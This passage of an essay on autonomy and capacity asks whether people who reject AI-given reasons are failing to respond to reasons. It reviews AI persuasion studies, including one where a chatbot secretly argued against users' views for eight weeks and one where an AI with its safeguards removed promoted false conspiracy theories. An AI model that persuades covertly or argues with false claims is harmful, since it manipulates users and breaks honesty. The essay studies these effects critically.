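Nina is easier to persuade. She accepts 23 reasons to Victor's nine, and would have scored higher than him, 12 to eight, if the test had included only sound reasons. But she accepts 60 per cent of the sound reasons and 55 per cent of the unsound ones, so the quality of a reason makes almost no difference to whether she accepts it. She makes 21 correct judgements, when tossing a coin would give 20 on average. Victor accepts 40 per cent of the sound reasons and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. He is stubborn and rejects 12 sound reasons, but he tells sound reasons from unsound ones much better than Nina does. If he had picked nine of the 40 reasons at random, the chance that at least eight were sound would have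 been only about one in a hundred.

A tester with the bias that Cairns and colleagues suspected in themselves would prefer Nina. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn against this mistake in *Situating Vulnerability*, a proposal for governing AI systems that speak to users in a caring, human way. They argue that consent on the surface is not evidence of autonomy, because a user under someone else's control may state her decision firmly, and a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to an assistant may be content. They therefore propose that an assistant never treat agreement as authorisation. The danger is greater if the assistant is persuasive, as experiments suggest it can be, because a user may then change her mind in response to its skill rather than the reason it offers.

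The example also assumes that somebody knows which reasons are sound. In practice the assistant would have to decide, and it could be wrong. If it did not know about Mara's painkiller, it would give her 1 point on the bleeding score instead of 2 and quote a risk that was too low. If she rejected the figure because it didn't seem to fit her case, she would be right, but the assistant would record a failure to respond to evidence. Whenever the assistant mistook good reasons for bad ones or bad for good, being better at telling them apart would make her do worse on the test.

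### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would vary the reasons and use ones that are new to the user and important by her own standards. Mara's response to a drug that causes no bleeding, or to one that prevents twice as many strokes, would reveal more than her response to a third repetition of the leaflet. The tester would record understanding, engagement, belief and conduct separately. In version C, recording conduct would mean finding out later whether she had taken the tablets.

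The test would also have to include considerations that should not change the patient's mind. An assistant cannot honestly slip 20 bad arguments about anticoagulants into a conversation with her, since she might act on one. But it can ask what she thinks of an argument it openly describes as weak, or mention points in favour of her refusal and see whether she accepts them uncritically. If she notices that a friend's nosebleed is weak evidence about her own risk of a major bleed, that is evidence that she can tell strong reasons from weak ones, even though her decision stays the same.

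How the assistant asks matters as much as what it asks. The user should have written information in a language she knows well, time to think, and the option of talking to someone she trusts instead. If she declines to answer, the assistant should not count her silence against her. In difficult cases, the clinicians who worked with Cairns wanted to ask more questions and see the patient again on another day. An assistant should be at least as cautious, because it usually knows less about the person.

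Mara must also be able to correct the tester. Xu and colleagues want users to be able to contest an assistant's assessment of them and have their objections make a difference. If Mara mentions her painkiller, the assistant should recalculate the bleeding risk before it draws any conclusion about her. Xu and colleagues also want an assistant to infer no more about a user than its response requires, let each assessment expire with the situation that prompted it, and prefer proportionate measures that are easy to reverse. They were writing about emotional dependence and delusion as well as decisions, but these safeguards suit this test because a record that Mara "does not respond to reasons" could affect how an assistant treated everything she said afterwards.

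A 7 per cent chance that someone lacks the capacity is far too low to justify withholding help, and even 32 per cent is weak grounds for treating a refusal as not the person's own. Either might justify a small step, such as explaining the figures in another way or suggesting that Mara tell her cardiologist what she has decided. These would do little harm if she is competent, and could help if she has misunderstood something.

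## What experiments show about people given reasons by AI

Researchers have tried the first part of the assistant's test on tens of thousands of people. An AI gives someone reasons against a view she holds, and the researchers measure how much her view changes. It may change because the reasons are good, because there are many of them, or because she trusts the AI. Most of the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, though some come closer than others.

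### Conversations with conspiracy believers

The participants in the best-known study were rather like Mara in version B. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each explained the theory and the evidence for it to an AI. The AI then argued against the theory or, in a comparison group, talked about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

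An influential view held that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Many people still believe after a fall of a fifth, but the fall shows that holding a conspiracy theory is poor evidence that someone cannot respond to reasons. Having resisted earlier arguments is also poor evidence, because in a later experiment by the same researchers, people who said they had often met counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. Perhaps nobody had addressed their particular reasons for the belief before, just as nobody may have asked Mara about the nervous technician.

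The follow-up, *Just the Facts*, tested what had caused the earlier effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 1,290 American adults to rate their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
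| They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. Without it, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and sympathy for the victims. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject.

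These results count against the idea that the AI charms people or wears them down. They are weaker evidence against smaller influences, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. For example, the warning about the AI's aim had no detectable effect, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intention to persuade does reduce persuasion. Removing the evidence also removed the citations and precise figures that make a message look well informed. So the experiment shows that people respond to what looks like evidence, but not whether they can tell good evidence from bad.

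People who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, but this is weak evidence that facts and logic persuaded them, because people readily misreport their reasons. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had AI agents argue for options chosen by coin flip. Of the 50 experts working with the agents, 77 per cent later repeated the agent's talking points when justifying their own decisions.

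### Whether the speaker matters

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell by a similar amount among 955 participants whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. If people were deferring to the AI as an impartial authority, the same arguments should have worked less well when they seemed to come from a human.

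*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. Many participants assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

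The two results may be compatible. Evidence can largely settle whether a conspiracy happened, but not when to exercise, so the speaker may matter more in the second kind of conversation. Tomaino's comparison was also with an ordinary participant, not an expert. Still, his result raises a difficulty for the assistant's test, since someone who stops defending her view because the other speaker seems immovable has not come to think the reasons are any better.

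Trust also makes some difference in conversations about conspiracies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, added about two points to the effect. But people with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points more than the comparison group. Distrust like Mara's in version D therefore need not stop someone from responding to an AI's arguments, although it could easily explain why a particular person ignored them.

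### How much the number of claims explains

Political opinions are a harder test, because informed people can reasonably disagree about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and compared ways of training and instructing them. Additional training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Both worked by exploiting the models' ability to produce relevant information quickly. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion reduced accuracy.

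That finding is worrying, but it does not show that the false claims persuaded people. The more persuasive models made more claims, and the true ones may have had most of the effect. The loss of accuracy also seems avoidable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a newer model that made almost three times as many claims per message, 95.7 per cent of which passed the test for accuracy.

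*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people. The comparison group had a neutral chat with an AI. On British policy questions, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI persuaders moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

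AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. This is the strongest evidence so far that people respond to the quantity of claims without checking their quality. But it is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned participants to hear accurate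 or inaccurate claims.

The effect of quantity also has more than one possible explanation, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two explanations, people are responding to the content of the claims. A list of irrelevant claims would work as well only in the third. The short replies in *Just the Facts* fit the second explanation best. They contained about a third fewer claims and were no less effective, perhaps because one good answer can undermine a conspiracy theory, while a political opinion usually rests on a balance of considerations.

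Most of the movement in political opinion did not last. When 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Participants may have forgotten good reasons or heard replies to them, so the fading does not prove that they had changed their minds for bad ones. But it does mean that agreement at the end of a conversation is a poor guide to what someone will think months later.

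Agreement also doesn't reliably predict what people do. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised average donations by 21 pence over the neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that the conversations that change attitudes most do not always change behaviour most. An experiment that measured only opinion would therefore miss a problem like Mara's in version C.

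### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these people knew they were in a conversation about the disputed subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

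The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

The result fits the view that people change their minds only when they attend to reasons, but it also fits the simpler explanation that an open conversation contains far more argument than occasional remarks do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no group heard deliberately weak arguments. It does show that a lack of change in people's views can be misleading. An assistant that had mentioned strokes to Mara now and then for two months might record that she had ignored its reasons, when she had hardly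 considered them.

### Arguing for false conclusions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest to an experiment on the quality of reasons in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and an AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so the AI nearly always had the better case when arguing against them. The study had no neutral group because earlier studies had found almost no change after unrelated chats.

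The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale of 0 to 100 and what share of the AI's relevant claims were false.

| Version of the AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
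| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

With the first two versions, people moved about as far towards a probably false theory as away from it. In the first experiment, they also rated the arguments for the theory slightly stronger than those against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). On average, they resembled Nina, who accepted sound and unsound reasons at nearly the same rate.

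But the comparison with Nina is unfair in one respect, because a sensible person who cannot check a document that an AI has invented and presented as real has some reason to change her mind. Like King George, she may be responding to her evidence but not to the reasons there actually are. If the assistant told Mara about an invented trial in which anticoagulants prevented 100 strokes instead of 25, and she agreed to take the drug, her agreement would show that evidence could affect her, but not that she could tell when someone was deceiving her.

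Participants' responses to being corrected support this more charitable reading. Those who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. If they had merely become attached to a new opinion, they would have kept more of it. But some may simply have followed the latest speaker or reacted against being tricked.

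The third version of the AI gives the best evidence that quality matters. When it had to use accurate arguments, it became roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while its effectiveness at arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the drop occurred because the AI declined to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When the researchers compared only conversations where the AI would have argued for either side, the better case still had an advantage, but only about 3 points, and the true advantage could be close to zero.

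Accurate claims can also mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguments for the theories increased belief, because the AI could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. A person who checked every claim and found it true could still reach the wrong conclusion unless she noticed what was missing, which takes more knowledge than most people have about most subjects.

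The averages do not show that the better case, the one against the theory, had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for one. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, found a larger difference in what people would say in public. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in support of it by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by no more than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe, or they may fear looking foolish. If the first explanation is right, asking what someone would do with a new belief is a better test of her judgement than asking whether she holds it.

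Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their views further toward its position, whichever side it took. To that extent, the shift reflected their confidence in the AI rather than the merits of its argument.

### Separating good reasons from quantity and trust

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues varied the side the AI took, but this also changed the supply of true facts, the number of falsehoods and how agreeable the AI seemed. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the claims supported the conclusion, and keep the conclusion, the speaker and the number of claims the same. Argyle and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse, comparing four kinds of AI message that differed in how tailored or interactive they were. All four changed political attitudes. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026),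 the underlying claims stayed the same, and tailoring and dialogue added nothing to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. This suggests that presentation matters less than many theories of persuasion predict, but the study did not test whether worse claims would have worked as well.

A cleaner experiment should use unsound arguments with flaws that participants could detect. For example, an argument could cite a true statistic that is clearly labelled as describing a different group of patients, to test whether participants notice that it does not apply, whereas an invented statistic mostly tests whether they happen to know the real one. The experimenters could vary trust separately, as in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where an adviser argued for the correct answer in either all or half of the opening rounds and participants received feedback.

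If people respond to good reasons, a list of sound arguments should persuade them more than an equally long list of unsound ones. If length persuades them, padding either list with irrelevant claims should increase its effect. If trust persuades them, they should follow an adviser with a good record even when its argument contains a flaw they could have spotted.

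## Refusals that ignore evidence: factual error and difference of values

Someone who keeps her view after hearing good evidence may have failed to respond to it, or she may have had no reason to change her mind. The persuasion experiments measured how much people changed their views, which seldom shows why others didn't. Mara's cardiologist needs to know why she is refusing, because a refusal based on a mistake about her heart calls for a different response from one based on her priorities.

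A refusal is evidence-resistant if the person maintains it after someone offers them evidence that seems to count against it. Mara's case could illustrate at least five sources of such a refusal.

| Source of the refusal | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | She knows that the drug prevents strokes, but not that her condition causes them | Telling her |
| A false belief that evidence would correct | She thinks her painkiller already prevents clots | An explanation from a pharmacist |
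| A false belief that evidence would not correct | She thinks the tracing is a fake (version B) | No evidence that anyone could offer |
| A different weighting of outcomes | She minds a major bleed more than twice as much as a stroke (version A) | Different figures, or a change in what she minds |
| A commitment she does not hold on evidence | She has vowed never to take a drug that alters her blood | A change in the commitment |

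In each case Mara has heard the figures and still refuses. Her refusal clearly shows that she is not responsive to reasons only when it rests on a false belief that evidence would not change. On Knutzen's view, missing information also makes her choice less autonomous, but a short conversation can supply it.

### Three questions for the person refusing

Three questions, asked in order, help to tell these sources apart.

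1. What does she expect to happen if she accepts the treatment, and if she refuses it?
2. Would her choice stand if the facts were otherwise?
3. What matters to her, and how does the choice serve it?

Asking a person what she expects from her decision reveals gaps and mistakes, provided the questions cover every important consequence. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 ruling about a 27-year-old woman with autism. An experienced psychiatrist had assessed her but had not explored the loss of her placement as a consequence. This omission was enough to undermine his assessment, even though no other expert had contradicted it.

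In the second question, the assessor should vary the fact on which the person and her doctor disagree. In version B, the cardiologist can ask Mara whether she would take the drug if the tracing were genuine. If she says yes, her own values favour treatment and she is refusing only because of the false belief. If she says she would still rather risk a stroke than a bleed, the false belief makes no difference to her choice. Her refusal then has the same basis as in version A, which an assessor would miss by stopping once they discovered the false belief.

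In version A, Mara's expectations match the leaflet, so the cardiologist has no disputed fact to vary. He can vary the figures instead, as Fischer and Ravizza's imagined interviewer did, to check that her refusal depends on them. When he asks what matters to her, she might say that her sister died of a bleed.

Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, describes a case in which asking a patient why she refuses treatment can uncover missing or mistaken information. Isobel, a 60-year-old widow, has pneumonia that a short course of antibiotics would cure. She refuses them because she has had a "good innings" and is tired of life. Pugh thinks her doctors should ask why she feels this way. If she is lonely, she may not know about local befriending schemes or may have a false idea of what they are like. If she has considered such alternatives and still prefers to die,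 for reasons that fit her other values, Pugh thinks the doctors should respect her decision.

The answers can be wrong, because people often misjudge their own reasons and because a patient who sees the point of the second question can protect her refusal by saying that she would refuse anyway. Her past choices are a useful check on what she says. To find out whether she would give up a false belief in response to evidence, someone also has to offer her the evidence, preferably in more than one form and from more than one source.

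### Unwise decisions in English law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, makes a similar distinction. People are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision alone does not rebut that presumption. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to decide. She is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate her choice.

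Pugh observes that the requirement to weigh information is in tension with Lord Donaldson's 1992 statement that a capable adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The two are compatible if the Act requires only an ability to weigh information, because a patient, like Wolf's free agent, can have that ability and use it badly.

The Act's test grew out of Re C, which The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* reported. C, a 68-year-old man with schizophrenia, was a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and doctors gave him at most a 15 per cent chance of surviving without amputation. He refused it, and less drastic treatment succeeded, but the hospital would not promise not to amputate later. Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information,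 believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C's illness had not been shown to prevent him from doing these things, and forbade amputation without his written consent. According to University Hospital Southampton, C probably lived for at least another ten years. The ruling did not depend on his survival, which does not prove that he judged the odds well.

The diagnosis did not determine capacity either. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a 73-year-old man who also had schizophrenia and refused an amputation that doctors thought necessary to save his life. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and his illness did leave him without the capacity to decide.

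In the Court of Protection's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), a different C refused dialysis after a suicide attempt damaged her kidneys. One of her doctors put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85 to 95 per cent. Two psychiatrists thought she could not use or weigh this prognosis, partly because she kept rejecting it. Mr Justice MacDonald disagreed. Her records showed that doctors had often told her that recovery was uncertain, so some of her pessimism was reasonable. At other times she accepted that she might recover but said she did not want the life she would return to. She had lost her home and her business, and she had always prized youth, looks and a life that "sparkles".

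MacDonald held that giving a fact no weight does not by itself make a person unable to weigh it. The best evidence that this applied to C came from her daughter, who reported that C had repeatedly said she did not care whether her kidneys improved. If so, C would have made the same choice even on the most hopeful forecast. But C had earlier hoped to recover, and had said that she would not wish to live if she needed dialysis for the rest of her life. MacDonald called the case finely balanced and left her doctors free to keep trying to persuade her.

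The 2005 Act replaced Thorpe's word "believing" with "using", which left it unclear whether a patient who disbelieves her doctors can have capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces much of the 2024 ruling that resolved this. The case concerned Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disease whose organs were failing. She did not accept that she would soon die, and she wanted experimental treatment abroad so that she could "die trying to live". She had no identifiable mental illness, and two psychiatrists had concluded that she had capacity, but in 2023 a judge held that she lacked it because she did not believe her doctors. She died weeks later. The Court of Appeal set the finding aside, holding that disbelief may indicate that a patient cannot understand or weigh information but does not by itself prove that she cannot.

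Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) defends Thirumalesh by arguing that her beliefs expressed her autonomy because they came from her desire to survive. But Mara in version B may distrust the tracing because she wants to be healthy, and that desire would not make her belief any more responsive to the condition of her heart. A better defence appeals to Thirumalesh's aim. Someone who wants to die trying to live has a reason to pursue a remote chance, even if her doctors are right about how remote it is. If Thirumalesh would have made the same choice had she accepted their forecast, her mistake did not make that choice less autonomous.

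A 2025 ruling, CT v Lambeth, treats "insight" in the same way. The first judge had expected CT to use or weigh the fact that he had mental impairments (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*). The appeal judge found this circular, since a patient who disputes his diagnosis would almost inevitably fail the capacity test (Mental Health Law Online, *Case (Insight and capacity). CT v London Borough of Lambeth*). Assessors must now share the relevant information with the person instead of expecting them to identify it, and must record exactly what they mean by a lack of insight.

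After these rulings, Mara's disbelief in version B does not by itself show that she lacks capacity. An assessor would have to show that she cannot understand, use or weigh the information about her heart, and that an impairment of her mind or brain is the cause. A delusional illness might satisfy both conditions. If she is simply suspicious and has a healthy brain, she has capacity in law, however little the evidence affects her.

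The law differs from accounts of reasons-responsiveness in requiring an impairment. Pugh argues that it hardly matters why someone lacks an ability she needs for an autonomous decision. That seems right about autonomy. The impairment requirement makes better sense as a limit on official power, since without it a court could override the decisions of anyone whose convictions seemed fixed enough.

### The Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood

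Nearly all Jehovah's Witnesses refuse whole blood, red and white cells, platelets and plasma, according to *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment*. They base the refusal on biblical commands to abstain from blood, though many accept products such as albumin and clotting factors. In Pugh's example, Jack is bleeding heavily after a car accident and refuses a transfusion because he believes it would bar him from the afterlife.

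Jack correctly expects to die without a transfusion. But he would presumably accept one if he thought God allowed it, so his refusal, like Mara's in version B, depends on a disputed belief. The three questions do not distinguish his case from hers.

In "Should Informed Consent Be Based on Rational Beliefs?" (1997), Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that autonomous choice requires rational beliefs and that Jehovah's Witnesses' belief about blood is irrational. *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock 2012) sets out their two charges against the belief. The first is that it is unresponsive to evidence, because the Witnesses' literal reading ignores the Bible's historical setting and the conflicts between its books. The second is that it is inconsistent with other things the Witnesses accept, such as communion, in which Christians drink the "blood" of Jesus. Savulescu and Momeyer still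 oppose forced transfusion, partly for reasons other than autonomy, but they want doctors to challenge the belief and try to correct it.

Bock answers the charge about communion well by saying that Witnesses regard the wine as a symbol. His answer about evidence is that only evidence from the afterlife or from God could change a Witness's mind, which sounds like an admission that nothing will. But it also points to a real difference between Jack and Mara, because the clinic can repeat her tracing, while no test could show whether God forbids transfusions. Weimer only requires people to respond to available evidence, and Jack may not be ignoring any that would settle the question.

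Some relevant evidence is available, including historical work on the passages that Witnesses cite. Bock reports Osamu Muramoto's claim that the Witnesses' organisation strongly discourages members from discussing critical religious questions with outsiders and can expel them for it. If this is true, it makes members less responsive to reasons than they could be, and Bock agrees that it would raise serious doubts about their rationality. But he points out that few people, religious or not, have tested their convictions against the best rival views. Requiring this of patients would disqualify most of them.

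A narrower standard, which Bock takes from Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, avoids that result. Under it, a belief is irrational only if the evidence against it is overwhelming, and obviously so to almost everyone with similar knowledge and intelligence. Mara's belief about the tracing is probably irrational by this standard once she has seen repeat tracings and heard independent opinions. Jack's belief is not, and his doctors can conclude this without judging his theology. The procedure should therefore also require the assessor to ask, when a refusal depends on a disputed belief, whether any available evidence ought to settle the dispute.

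Pugh also defends Jack by suggesting that some items of faith are assumptions that a believer chooses to live by, for the sake of a relationship with God or a way of life she values. They differ from ordinary beliefs, which aim at truth and which people cannot adopt at will. Like Odysseus at the mast, the believer gives up a freedom, in her case the freedom to follow the evidence on certain matters, for something more important to her. This defence works only if she understands that she lacks the evidence to justify belief and has a practical reason for her commitment.

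This is a good description of some religious people, but many Witnesses would reject it. They think God has in fact forbidden blood, and they do not regard this as an assumption they have chosen. So Pugh's defence protects the reflective believer better than the straightforward one, who may be the more typical patient. Culver and Gert's standard protects both. Pugh's account is still useful for the last of the three questions, because it directs attention to whether the refusal is part of a wider commitment. If Jack follows none of the religion's other teachings, it is less clear that his refusal expresses such a commitment.

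### Anorexia and values that an illness may have shaped

Anorexia nervosa creates the opposite difficulty. Some patients believe that they are overweight when they are dangerously thin, which is a factual error like Mara's in version B. Pugh's Keira makes no such error. She is 43, has been ill for years, and knows that refusing to eat is putting her life at risk, but what matters to her is staying thin. The three questions would place her with Mara in version A, although many people doubt that she is as able to decide as Mara is.

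Jacinta Tan and colleagues explain the doubt by saying that such refusals rest on pathological values. Pugh objects that this is circular, because giving excessive importance to thinness is part of the definition of anorexia. Calling the value pathological only repeats the diagnosis and does not show that someone who acts on the value fails to govern herself.

The Act's code of practice refers instead to a compulsion that may be too strong to ignore. In a case that Pugh cites, a judge found that a patient's "obsessive fear of weight gain" made her incapable of weighing the advantages and disadvantages of eating. This description fits a patient who wants to eat but cannot, just as Mara in version C wants to take her tablet. It fits Keira less well if she identifies with her desire to be thin.

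Pugh finds the idea of an evaluative delusion more promising. A patient has one if she lacks any reliable means of finding out what is worth caring about. Ranking her values wrongly is not enough, since by that standard doctors could dismiss Isobel for caring too much about company. Pugh cites evidence of rigid thinking in anorexia, which suggests that some patients have such delusions.

The assessor therefore has to ask whether anything could change how much thinness matters to Keira. Mara in version A might mind bleeds less after meeting someone who had recovered from one. But rigidity alone cannot settle the question, because Jack may be just as immovable. If Keira's concern about her weight had arrived with the illness, conflicted with other things she still loved, and eased whenever her health improved, that would be stronger evidence that her priorities came from the illness. Establishing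 this takes time and knowledge of her past, which doctors in an emergency may not have.

Courts do not always look for such a pattern. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* criticises them for treating the apparent irrationality of an anorexic patient's reasoning as proof of incapacity, and so judging her by a standard outside her own outlook. The criticism is fair when a judge relies only on how the patient ranks thinness and survival, but weaker when there is independent evidence that the illness has changed what she can take into account.

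### Vaccine refusal and distrust

Refusing a vaccine often involves both a factual belief and a value, because distrust involves both. Someone who distrusts a health agency may think it has concealed side effects in the past, which is a factual claim. She may also object that it puts public targets ahead of patients like her, which is partly a complaint about its priorities.

*Vaccine Refusal* judges beliefs by how people reach them, not by their content. People who had only the naked eye to go by were rational to believe that the sun went round the earth. On this view, people are irrational if they avoid available information from methods that have proved reliable elsewhere, but *Vaccine Refusal* argues that most of the refusers it considers do not do this. The argument is a useful warning against inferring a faulty process from a false conclusion, but it leaves open how to classify someone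 who has looked at the information and rejected it because of its source.

Suppose a man refuses a vaccine because he expects serious side effects to be common. When asked whether he would accept it if they were as rare as the government reports, he may say he would still refuse because he resents the pressure to have it. Then the disagreement is at least partly about values. If he says he would accept it, his belief about safety is decisive, and the next step is to find a source he trusts. A nurse who has treated his family for years might persuade him with the same figures he ignored on a government website.

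If she does, his belief was open to evidence, and he was rejecting only the source. Mara in version B is different because she adds each new source to the conspiracy. The refuser's case shows that an assessor needs to try more than one source before concluding that a false belief cannot be corrected. The psychiatrist who examined Thirumalesh declined to call her beliefs delusional, because they matched the views of people she loved and trusted. Relying on one's family can lead to error, but it is an ordinary way of responding to evidence.

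### The values inside a capacity test

The procedure assumes that an assessor can examine how someone decides without judging what she values. Freyenhagen argues that supposedly neutral accounts of autonomy rely on norms, and the same is true of capacity tests. Some tests rule out particular choices, as when a social worker thinks that nobody could autonomously choose to live in squalor. Others rule out particular reasons. Even a test that requires only certain abilities favours a way of living. Freyenhagen notes that requiring people to understand and weigh all the relevant information for every decision would impose an examined life on those who do not want one.

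In the King's College case, one psychiatrist counted it against C that she could not put herself in her daughters' shoes. Another looked for a "balanced, nuanced" position, and MacDonald was concerned that this set the standard too high. Concern for one's children and a balanced outlook are admirable, but a person can decide about her own dialysis without either. O'Shea quotes Demian Whiting's objection to such requirements, which is that respect for patients' decisions exists largely to protect patients from other people's values, so it can hardly depend on their sharing those values.

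Natalie Banner and George Szmukler accept that assessors make evaluative judgements, and they propose constraining these through what they call radical interpretation. As Pugh describes it, the assessor considers how a strange belief or choice fits with the patient's other beliefs, values and actions, and with the world. A poor fit is a reason to ask more questions, but it does not settle whether the patient has capacity. C's refusal fitted the life she had led, whereas the same refusal from a devoted grandmother with plans for the summer would call for an explanation. Pugh concedes that hospitals may not have time for such conversations, but he thinks that hospitals that skip them will make more mistakes about who has capacity.

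Radical interpretation reduces the influence of the assessor's values but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what counts as a poor fit. Freyenhagen responds by giving up the search for neutrality and asking whether reasonable people could accept the values a test contains. By that standard, requiring Mara to be able to take in evidence about her heart is easy to defend. She accepts the requirement herself in version B, since she believes that she has followed the evidence and that the clinic has falsified it. A requirement to prefer a long life to a sparkling one would be much harder to defend, because C had considered that preference and rejected it.

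This separation may be less clear in Keira's case. A doctor who says that her illness has distorted her values needs some view of what undistorted values would be like. If she fell ill as a child, her life before the illness may not supply one. The doctor should then state that view openly, as assessors must now do when they rely on a lack of insight, so that Keira or someone speaking for her can dispute it.

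## Whether rejecting expert AI advice is a failure to respond to reasons

In version D, Mara accepts that anticoagulants prevent strokes but gives no weight to what the assistant tells her about her own heart. She has no theory that anyone faked anything. She just doesn't believe this source. If the assistant knows far more cardiology than she does, there is a simple argument that she is failing to respond to reasons:

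1. The AI is more reliable than the user on this question.
2. If a source is more reliable than you are on a question, you have a reason to believe what it says.
3. The user does not believe what the AI says.
4. So the user fails to respond to a reason.

Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that the user lacks autonomy, because someone who ignores good advice once may still be able to take it. But an assistant that accepted the argument would count every disagreement against the user.

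The conclusion also doesn't follow as it stands, because people can respond to a reason without being convinced by it. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she needs the drug, and an assistant that answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time tells her that she does. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should rise to about 31 per cent. If it does, she has given the advice the weight it deserves, even though she still doesn't believe it.

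### Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

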